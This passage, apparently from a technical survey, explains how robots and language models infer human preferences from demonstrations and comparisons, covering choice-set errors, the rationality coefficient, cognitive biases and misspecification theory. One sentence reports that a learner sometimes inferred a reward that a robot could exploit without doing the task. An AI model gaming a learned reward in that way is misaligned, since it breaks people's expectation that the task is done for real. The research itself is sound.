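In all three tasks and in the simulations, the researchers made it hard or impossible for people to demonstrate what they wanted. A learner that assumes a small choice set should do well under these conditions. The tests don't measure how much information that learner wastes when the person is a capable teacher.

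### Which way to err

The best advice depends on whether the person could choose the best option. In both columns below, the owner cares about the rug and demonstrates the best route they can. The figures show how strongly the learner believes that the owner cares about the rug.

| Options the learner assumes | Owner can take any route and shows AROUND | Owner can only show OVER |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.731 | 0.119 |
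| The demonstrated route or HALT | 0.5 | 0.234 |
| Only the demonstrated route | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the owner can take any route, the full set is correct, and a learner that assumes one of the smaller sets in the table misses the evidence that the owner passed up OVER. If the owner can only demonstrate OVER, every option the learner adds to the set makes its belief less accurate. Freedman and colleagues found that large sets were benign when the best option was open to the person, while Jonnavittula and Losey studied people who couldn't demonstrate what they wanted. An inexperienced user controlling an assistive robot is closer to the second situation, so assuming a small set is safer there.

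Learning nothing is harmless in this example because a robot with a belief of 0.5 that the rug matters already goes AROUND. A robot that started with a belief of 0.2 would go OVER. If it assumed the demonstrator could choose any of the three options, a demonstration of AROUND would raise its belief to 0.405, and it would switch to AROUND. If it assumed the demonstrated route was the only option, its belief would stay at 0.2 and it would keep crossing the rug.

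Assuming that the person had few options is also not always cautious. With β = 1, dropping HALT from the learner's set of options raises its belief that the owner cares about the rug from 0.731 to 0.766 after a demonstration of AROUND. This happens because an owner who cares about the rug is more likely to halt by mistake. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof excludes such cases by assuming that people make no mistakes.

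The results from Freedman and colleagues fit this explanation. Their learner allowed for mistakes, and it tended to be overconfident when its set of options was too small. The makeup of the set can also affect the learner when no options are missing, because the formula counts near-duplicates as separate options.

### Being uncertain about the options

A learner can allow for more than one possible choice set. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the owner having all three options and having only OVER, regardless of whether the rug matters. If the owner demonstrates AROUND, they must have had all three options, so the learner's belief that the rug matters rises to 0.731, as it would if the learner had assumed the full set. If the owner demonstrates OVER, the belief falls only to 0.396, and the robot still goes around.

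Repeated demonstrations also help. After ten demonstrations of OVER, the belief returns to 0.496. Even an owner who didn't care about the rug would have less than a 2 percent chance of showing OVER ten times in a row if they had β = 1 and could take any route, so the learner infers that the owner probably had no other option. By then, a learner that assumed all three options were available would be almost certain that the rug doesn't matter.

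*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) takes a similar approach, estimating the teacher's expertise together with their preferences. Its method recovered those preferences even when teachers lacked the skill to demonstrate them properly.

Economists rarely know which products a buyer considered, so they have studied hidden choice sets for decades. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) uses repeated choices to infer a household's options and preferences together. A household that only switches between two products probably considers only those two. The method requires at least three choices from each household, a choice set that stays the same over time, and some chance that the household picks each option in it. It also requires either a long record of purchases or a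 fairly small number of possible choice sets. When Aguiar and Kashaev applied it to US breakfast cereal purchases, they found that ignoring the hidden sets biased estimates of how buyers respond to prices.

A robot has less evidence, because it may see only a few demonstrations and people trying to teach it well seldom show it their worse options.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that everyone has some minimum number of options, so its method gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. Suppose a perfectly rational owner has at least two of the three options in the rug example, so they take either their best or their second-best route. AROUND is the best route if the rug matters and the second best if it doesn't, so demonstrating it doesn't show whether the rug matters. OVER still shows that the rug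 doesn't matter, because an owner who cared would rank it last. If an owner who cared about the rug had no option except OVER, the method would wrongly infer that they didn't care.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if the households had considered fewer deductibles than the company offered.

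A person's options can also depend on their preferences. For example, someone who dislikes driving may not own a car, so driving is missing from their choice set. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) calls this choice set confounding and finds evidence of it in surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. The methods for cereal and insurance allow for this dependence, but the calculation for the uncertain learner above does not.

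*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that researchers must either restrict their model of how choice sets arise or collect better data about choice sets. A robot could get such data by asking people. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot could look for feedback that seems implausible given the options it assumes the person had, then check those options with the person, but they have not tested this.

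### Inferring what was ruled out

Some roboticists start with a known reward and infer which behaviours are forbidden or impossible. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. If the learner started with a reward in which the rug mattered, it would assign a demonstration of OVER a probability of 0.090 if all three options were available and 0.269 if AROUND were blocked. The demonstration would therefore suggest that the way around was blocked.

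Inferring which options the person had is harder if the reward is unknown too. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same trajectories. In the rug example, OVER could come from an owner who doesn't care about the rug or from one who had no other route.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations by people with different goals but the same constraints, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep a safe distance from other cars. Its method, CoCoRL, describes each driver's behaviour by its average features. If two drivers both satisfy the constraints, so does any behaviour whose features are a weighted average of theirs. CoCoRL permits only such behaviour.

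The CoCoRL paper proves that the method's safe set is the largest set a learner can be sure is safe, and that the regret from using it falls to zero with enough demonstrations from perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational people. In tests on grid worlds and simulated driving, the learned constraints led to safe behaviour, including on new tasks. But CoCoRL doesn't infer what anyone wants, so someone still has to supply a reward function for each new task.

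*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) introduced a method that generates informative demonstrations, because inferring constraints from the available demonstrations can require many of them.

### Learning without a choice set

Other recent methods do not specify the options. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, study teachers who can use only some of the robot's actions, such as someone whose joystick moves an arm along one axis at a time. The robot assumes that the teacher reaches the right goal, perhaps by a clumsy route. It learns a reward for progress towards the goal, based on how close each state was to the end of a demonstration, and then searches for faster routes. With this method, a real robot arm completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds using ordinary imitation.

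The method suits tasks where only the goal matters. It wouldn't help the owner who can only demonstrate OVER, because a reward for progress gives the robot no reason to avoid the rug.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, also drop the reward function. Their method treats every action within some distance of a demonstrated one as something the person may have meant, and looks for a simple, consistent policy within those limits. In tests that included an air hockey task and demonstrations from 20 people, it learned more effective policies than existing imitation methods. The designer still has to choose this distance, and Sagheb and Losey recommend a smaller one for expert teachers than for beginners. The designer therefore needs to know how capable the teacher is, much as they need to know the teacher's choice set in reward-rational choice.

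*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) replaces the model of the person with training data. A learner trains on examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind them, then predicts the reward behind new behaviour. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, it could infer the reward from gestures towards the goal in which nothing was picked up. Robots trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 on a measure of how close they came to the goal, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. The learner needs many labelled examples for harder tasks. When the examples didn't cover all the situations a robot might explore, it sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

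## How rational the person is assumed to be

Even with the right choice set, a learner can misinterpret a person's choices if it assumes the wrong rationality coefficient, β, which determines how much it infers from each choice. In the table, the owner cares about the rug but demonstrates OVER by mistake.

| β the learner assumes | Probability of OVER if the rug matters | Probability of OVER if it does not | Belief that the rug matters |
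|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.993 | 0.00005 |

AROUND has the higher average reward as long as the belief that the rug matters is above one third. The robot therefore keeps going around with β = 0.1, but starts crossing the rug with either of the higher values.

Assuming too low a β slows learning. A robot that starts with a belief of 0.2 needs only one demonstration of AROUND to stop crossing the rug if it assumes β = 1, but seven if it assumes β = 0.1.

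More feedback can correct random mistakes. In this example, each demonstration of OVER multiplies the odds that the rug matters by e^(−2β), and each demonstration of AROUND multiplies them by e^β. Two correct demonstrations therefore cancel one mistake, whatever β the learner assumes. Assuming too high a β does the most harm when the robot has only a few human choices to learn from.

### Careful people and strong preferences

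Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a learner with only one kind of feedback can estimate the product of β and the reward's scale, but not either one separately. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games and warns that assuming the wrong noise level biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

A wrong scale is often harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change the best route. A learner that can choose the scale can therefore compensate for a wrong β. If it assumes β = 1 for a person with β = 2, it will infer rewards twice as large and plan the same behaviour. A wrong β causes trouble when something else fixes the scale, such as a list of candidate reward functions with specific values, as in the rug example.

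Combining several kinds of feedback also makes β matter. Comparisons and demonstrations depend on the same rewards, so the data can reveal the ratio of their coefficients. If the product of β and scale is 2 for comparisons and 0.5 for demonstrations, the person's β is four times as high for comparisons. A learner that assumes equal values will give the demonstrations too much weight. (The meta-choice adds another coefficient, β₀, which the learner also has to set.)

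To separate β from the reward, researchers usually fix the reward's scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which uses comparisons to personalise AI models, requires the reward weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the data show that β times the weight is 3 for one feature and 1 for the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and β is 4. The convention gives unique numbers only if the comparisons vary enough to separate the features, and those numbers can't show how strongly the person feels.

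Even if the learner knows β and exactly how a Boltzmann-rational person would act in every state, some ambiguity about the reward remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this information determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither affects which actions are best in that environment.

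### Measuring β with a known reward

If the learner already knows the reward, it can estimate β. Ghosal and colleagues use calibration tasks, in which they tell a person which reward function to pursue and collect feedback. For each kind of feedback, they then choose the β that makes the collected feedback most probable.

For example, an experimenter could ask someone to act as if the rug matters. If the person demonstrates AROUND seven times, HALT twice and OVER once, their average reward is 0.6. The best estimate of β is 1.06, the value at which the choice formula predicts that average.

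Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10 grids, where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. All reward functions had the same overall size, which gave β a fixed meaning. For each kind of feedback, the learner received five responses for each of four calibration rewards, then five more for the reward it had to infer. Its estimates of β were off by only about 0.05 on average.

When simulated people were very noisy, the learner with a fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value. Assuming too low a β made the estimated reward weights less accurate but hardly raised regret.

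### Why overestimating β is worse

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry.

1. If the person chooses perfectly, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever finite β the learner assumes.
2. The learner becomes more confident as its assumed β increases.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

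The proposition about mistakes depends on an upper bound. When an owner who cares about the rug demonstrates OVER, the bound is e^(−2β), because OVER is worth 2 less than the best route. The bound is 0.82 at β = 0.1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

The other two propositions are too strong. The proof about perfect choices leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose the owner doesn't care about the rug and correctly demonstrates OVER, but the learner also considers a reward function in which OVER is worth 2 and both AROUND and HALT are worth 0. With β = 1, the demonstration has probability 0.665 under the true reward and 0.787 under the false one, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is wrong.

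The same example shows that confidence doesn't always rise with β. If the learner starts at even odds between these two reward functions, it gives the false one a probability of 0.542 at β = 1 but only 0.502 at β = 5. The advice to err on the low side therefore rests on the bound for mistakes and on the simulations.

### Systematic biases

β describes random error, but people also err in predictable directions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases:

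- Myopia, in which people give too little weight to later rewards.
- Extremal bias, in which people judge a route mainly by its most intense moments.
- Optimism or pessimism, in which people misjudge how likely good outcomes are.

The simulated people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but they used the distorted values. The learner didn't know about the bias and could only fit β.

For demonstrations, fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias. When people had both biases, the learner's regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when it knew the biases, where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. The difference between the last two is within the noise here, but it was often large in other tests.

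Fitting β did not help with optimism, because the best value varied from one reward function to another and a β from the calibration tasks didn't carry over to a new reward. With extreme optimism or pessimism, the formula couldn't reproduce the person's behaviour well under any reward function. With extreme myopia, it fitted the behaviour well under nearly every reward function, so the learner couldn't tell them apart.

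How rational a person appears also depends on the kind of feedback they give. Someone who misjudges where a robot will slip may give bad demonstrations but still compare two finished routes correctly, since both outcomes are visible. Ghosal and colleagues suggest a robot could ask for the kind of feedback that a person's bias doesn't affect.

### Comparisons for noisy people

Demonstrations let people choose from many more options than comparisons do, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this makes demonstrations more informative only if people are fairly rational. When rationality (β) was equally low for both, the best comparison provided more information than the best demonstration.

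For example, a robot knows that its owner has one of four wishes: curtains open, curtains closed, heating up or heating down. Fulfilling the wish is worth 1, doing the opposite is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. In a demonstration, the owner chooses from 20 actions, 16 of which have nothing to do with curtains or heating. In the comparison, the owner chooses between opening and closing the curtains.

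| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 0.50 bits |

A noisy owner usually demonstrates one of the irrelevant actions. The comparison leaves out those actions, but it provides no information if the owner's wish is about heating. This limitation matters more when the owner is reliable enough to demonstrate the right action.

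A learner that chooses its own questions uses β, the person's assumed level of rationality, both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. Using the correct values mattered more for choosing questions than for interpreting answers, because a learner that assumed β = 1 throughout underestimated the value of comparisons. In another simulation, the learner assumed β = 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and the correct values mattered more for interpreting answers.

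### The study of seven users

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and letting the marker keep sliding if the player didn't press a key. For comparisons, players had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

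The learner fitted β on four reward functions and then inferred the fifth. Compared with assuming β = 1, this significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The seven participants provided 35 trials, but trials by the same person are not independent, so the evidence may be weaker than it would be from 35 independent trials.

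The method's main limitation is that someone has to tell people which reward to pursue. In the study, the screen showed participants the points for each colour. A household robot can't assign its owner preferences about the rug, and people may take more or less care when they act on their own preferences.

The scale problem also arises outside the laboratory, because calibration measures how consistently people choose when the stakes have a known size. An owner who cares more about the rug than participants cared about the points may choose more consistently than the calibrated β predicts. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β without a known reward by averaging over the possible reward functions, but the learner would then need another way to set the scale.

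### Separating rationality from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it is impossible to learn both a person's reward and their rationality from behaviour alone without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases.

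If an owner always goes AROUND, for example, many pairs explain it.

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| To protect the rug | Picks the best route |
| To ruin the rug | Picks the worst route |
| Nothing | Goes AROUND regardless of the rewards |
| To go AROUND for its own sake | Picks the best route |

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the robot then does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

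The choice formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged, so the probability of every choice stays the same. Reward-rational choice avoids this by assuming that β is not negative. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but their choices can't confirm it.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

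1. Every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. "Wants nothing and goes AROUND regardless" needs only that program and a few extra lines. The same is true of "wants to go AROUND for its own sake". Both are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. A sensible explanation also has to specify how far the person falls short of their own aims in each situation. This takes a lot of information, because biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods.

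Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about sensible explanations as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. Their point about reversed explanations doesn't depend on it. Turning "wants to protect the rug and chooses well" into "wants to ruin it and chooses badly" adds very little to a program, so favouring simpler programs hardly helps to choose between them. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either.

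Examining the person's decision process might help. In another example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game even though her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and think the cards give her good odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Different calculations would lead her to the same action. To use that difference, the learner would still have to know what each part of the calculation represents.

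### Replies to the argument

The conjecture has a gap. A sensible explanation may be complex, but so is the person's behaviour. The shortest program that generates the behaviour might do so from the person's actual wishes and biases. In that case, the explanation that the person "wants nothing" would be a slightly longer program built on the sensible one, and a search for the shortest explanation would find the sensible one first.

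The argument may also prove too much, since similar tricks produce absurd theories of physics that fit all the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that this is harmless in physics, because theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. The difference matters for preferences, because a robot that acted on the reversed reward function would deliberately ruin the rug.

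A commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares preferences to temperature, which is real even though people could number it in either direction. The comparison supports the view that preferences are more than an interpretation. But a thermostat works only if it is set up for the direction of the scale, and a robot has the same problem with a person's preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A follow-up, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a simple assumption can pick out a complex reward function. Requiring β to be positive is a simple assumption that excludes the reversed explanations but doesn't address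 systematic biases.

### A separate β for each comparison

Psychologists have documented many biases, and a learner can use their findings as assumptions about when people are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, proposes this for training language models. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the labeller's choice. The comparison then gets its own coefficient:

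β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))].

θ is the threshold at which β equals 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.1 has β = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has β = 0.02.

The judge assesses both the question and the labeller's answer. One well-known question describes Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A labeller who avoids this mistake should get a high β, even though the question often leads people to make it.

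Lowering β makes a biased choice weaker evidence for the chosen answer, but doesn't make it evidence for the other answer. If three labellers choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its comparison has more than three times the β of each of the others. The judge therefore has to distinguish biased choices from correct ones fairly clearly.

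The researchers tested the method on a dataset covering 29 biases, using constructed labels instead of real people's choices. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before this training, Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
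|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels per correct one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as β = 1, because a constant β only stretches or shrinks the learned rewards. Assigning β at random didn't help either. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent with varying β. The method did not significantly affect Mistral's performance on a separate truthfulness test.

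The gains depended on how accurately the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85 percent accuracy, varying β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also needed some correct answers to choose k and θ, and to reverse the judge's scores for biases that it consistently got backwards.

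Every question in these tests had a correct answer, but many real preferences concern questions that have none. If a labeller prefers a reassuring reply to a blunt one, they may have been swayed by its tone, or they may value reassurance. A judge that lowers β treats the preference as a mistake. The researchers acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method for situations where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

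## Whether people's choices follow the exponential rule

People may not choose by the exponential formula, which is derived from the principle of maximum entropy rather than from observed behaviour. A learner that knows a person's options and β may therefore still misread their choices.

### Near-copies of an option

The formula satisfies Luce's axiom, so the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. This is a problem when some options are near-copies of each other, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960.

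Suppose a designer lists ten slightly different paths across the rug instead of the single OVER path. Each has the same reward as OVER and so the same odds against AROUND, which gives the ten together ten times the weight OVER had relative to AROUND.

| Paths in the choice set | Belief that the rug matters after AROUND | After OVER |
|---|---|---|
| One OVER, one AROUND, HALT | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Ten OVER, one AROUND, HALT | 0.913 | 0.343 |
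| One OVER, ten AROUND, HALT | 0.555 | 0.058 |

Listing ten lines across the rug changes neither the owner nor the room, but the formula now predicts that an owner who cares about the rug will cross it half the time, up from 9 percent. Going AROUND therefore becomes stronger evidence that the owner cares about the rug, and going OVER becomes weaker evidence that the owner doesn't. This can change what the robot does after a demonstration of OVER. With the original list, its belief that the owner cares is 0.119, so it crosses the rug. With ten lines, the belief is 0.343, just above the threshold of one third, so it keeps going around.

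Real robots can't avoid near-copies, because they choose from a continuum of paths. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that the near-copies are also unevenly spread, with many more of them for a path through open space than for one that squeezes between two obstacles.

### Discounting similar paths

Their model, LESS, divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

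P(ξ | r) is proportional to exp(β · R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where the sum runs over every path ξ′ in the choice set. The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is highest when two paths have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. Ten identical lines across the rug each get a tenth of the weight, so the belief after AROUND returns to 0.731. If no two paths are alike, LESS gives the same probabilities as the exponential formula.

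The width of the bell curve determines which paths count as similar, and an algorithm sets that width from a sample of paths. The features can include some that don't affect the reward, such as which side of an obstacle a path passes on.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS in an online study. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right, with a third, clearly worse path as an attention check. Another group saw the same paths plus two more on the right. In the first group, 47.5 percent went left. The exponential formula therefore predicts that 23 percent of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts 47.5 percent.

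The observed share was 41 percent, which differs significantly from the exponential prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The second group had only 37 people, so the study is better evidence against the exponential formula than for LESS. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

LESS improves inference only if people behave as it assumes. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of person, LESS inferred the reward better than the exponential formula when the simulated people followed LESS, and worse when they followed the exponential formula.

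The researchers also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The learner had to estimate the formula's denominator from a random sample of paths, and the researchers checked how much its results varied between samples. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results from single demonstrations with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no difference at 300.

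When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS gave less consistent results than the exponential formula. This is probably because a learner using the exponential formula learns most from demonstrations in sparse regions, and a pool of 12 usually contains some. These few unusual demonstrations then dominate the result, which makes it stable but not necessarily correct. The test could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

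### Which errors a learner can survive

The formula can also be wrong in ways that don't involve near-copies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which differences between the real person and the model still leave the learner with a usable reward function.

They imagine a learner with unlimited data that settles on a reward function which, under its model, would produce exactly the behaviour it has seen. The model is robust to an error if every reward function the learner could settle on is equivalent to the true one. They use a lenient definition of equivalence, where both reward functions have the same best behaviour, and a strict one, where both rank every possible way of behaving, including random mixtures, in the same order.

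A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error in that assumption, even by the lenient standard. Suppose an owner who cares about the rug usually goes AROUND but occasionally goes OVER. The model treats every action the owner takes as best, so it gives the two routes equal reward. It identifies the best actions correctly only if the person takes all of the best actions and no others, in which case the assumption is true. By the strict standard, the model fails even when people choose perfectly, because their choices never show how they would rank OVER and HALT.

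By the lenient standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more deviation from the exponential rule. It identifies the best behaviour whenever people take the best actions more often than any others and take every action at least sometimes. For example, suppose the owner goes AROUND 60 percent of the time, goes OVER 30 percent and HALTs 10 percent. The learner wrongly concludes that the owner prefers OVER to HALT, but correctly concludes that AROUND is best.

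By the strict standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. The learner treats the logarithms of the odds as differences in reward. If the rug matters, AROUND is worth 1 more than HALT, and HALT is worth 1 more than OVER, so HALT is as good as a coin toss between the other two. Now suppose the owner's choices give differences of 1.5 and 1. The learner ranks the three routes correctly but thinks the coin toss is better than HALT. To get every such mixture right, the error must multiply all the differences by the same factor, which is what a wrong β does. β may depend on what the person wants but not on where they are, so someone who takes more care near lava than on open ground breaks the condition.

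These results apply to Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action version of the model. Under the strict standard, the version with soft values also tolerates only a wrong β. Under the lenient standard, Skalse and Abate found no simple description of which errors it tolerates.

### Wrong discount rates

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number by which people multiply a reward for each step they have to wait for it. Suppose the person's factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. At 0.89, a bonus of 8.9 followed one step later by a penalty of 10 is worth exactly zero, so the learner can add a million such pairs to its reward function without changing how well the function fits. At 0.9, each pair is worth −0.1, and a million of them outweigh everything the person cares about.

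A robot that also plans with a factor of 0.89 does not notice the pairs either, so it can still behave well where it watched the person. It may behave badly if it uses the reward function elsewhere or with a different discount factor. The purpose of learning therefore matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot needs someone's true reward function to understand their preferences, but not just to imitate their behavior.

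### Whether small errors stay small

The 2023 theory treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had already studied the size of errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), and found one pessimistic result and one optimistic one.

The pessimistic result applies when people choose from a continuum of actions. For any set of demonstrations and any model, there is a hypothetical person who almost matches the model but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The proof constructs someone who behaves as the model predicts except at the demonstrated actions. In one example, a person with a certain reward function is a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around the observed one than the model predicts. If the interval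 is narrow enough, the person still hardly ever acts within it, so the model's predictions are almost right. But the learner has seen only that action and infers the wrong reward function from it.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and their optimistic result excludes them. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. On average over possible datasets, the error then satisfies

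‖learned θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions. Halving D halves the bound.

The bound can be very loose, because c is small when people choose reliably. For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by θ, the curvature is 0.25 at θ = 0 but only 0.0066 at θ = 5. If θ could be anywhere from −5 to 5, a D of 0.01 would allow a squared error of about 3.

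They also tested how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward in practice. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to later rewards. In a lunar landing game, the learner inferred the landing pad's location from the actions of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In every test, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

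To test real behaviour, the researchers had ten people play the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately. The learner had only one unknown number to infer in each of these tasks, so a wrong reward function was unlikely to fit the data by accident.

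Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any preferences, while two reward functions with tiny values can be close together and rank everything in opposite orders. Their own measure ignores scale and runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the same ranking.

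By this measure, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error, however closely it matches the person. This is because people with weak preferences would behave almost the same way if those preferences were reversed. If AROUND, HALT and OVER are worth 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the owner goes AROUND 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent if the rewards are reversed. A model that is wrong by less than one percentage point can therefore get the owner's preferences backwards. The mistake does almost no harm here because the owner hardly cares, but it is a complete failure under a measure that ignores scale.

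The two groups also disagree about discounting. Skalse and Abate show that even the slightest error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the reward, whereas Hong and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks with the error in the discount factor. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the cancelling pairs of bonuses and penalties. Their bound is also weak in practice. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it only guarantees that D is below about 7.3, while guessing uniformly at random would never give a D above 1.4.

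A designer who can restrict the reward function to a few meaningful features is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe, while a designer using a neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to the one Skalse and Abate describe.

### Uneven attention

People comparing two answers from a language model may notice a formatting error at once but miss a subtle factual mistake. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one pair to the next:

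log-odds of choosing i over j = η + β · (R(i) − R(j)).

Here β measures how much attention the person gives the pair, and η covers habits such as favouring the answer shown first. Both can vary from pair to pair. If η is 0 and β is the same for all pairs, the learner recovers the right reward up to scale.

Uneven attention can reverse the ranking inferred from people's choices. If answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0, and people pay close attention only when they compare B with C, the inferred ranking can put B above A.

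| Comparison | Attention (β) | How often people choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 0.2 | 60% |
| B against C | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the standard reward model gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. The model overrates B because B won the one comparison that people examined carefully. More votes don't help, because the model approaches these values as the data grows.

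A model with a single reward for each answer can fit the data exactly only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. Here the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0. Fitting the standard model gives the closest consistent set of rewards and discards the inconsistent part of the data.

A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of habits η would produce the observed votes. An even split is especially ambiguous, since the two answers may be equally good or people may have missed an important difference. Even if the learner knows β and there are no habits to correct for, halving attention that is already low roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed to tell which answer is better.

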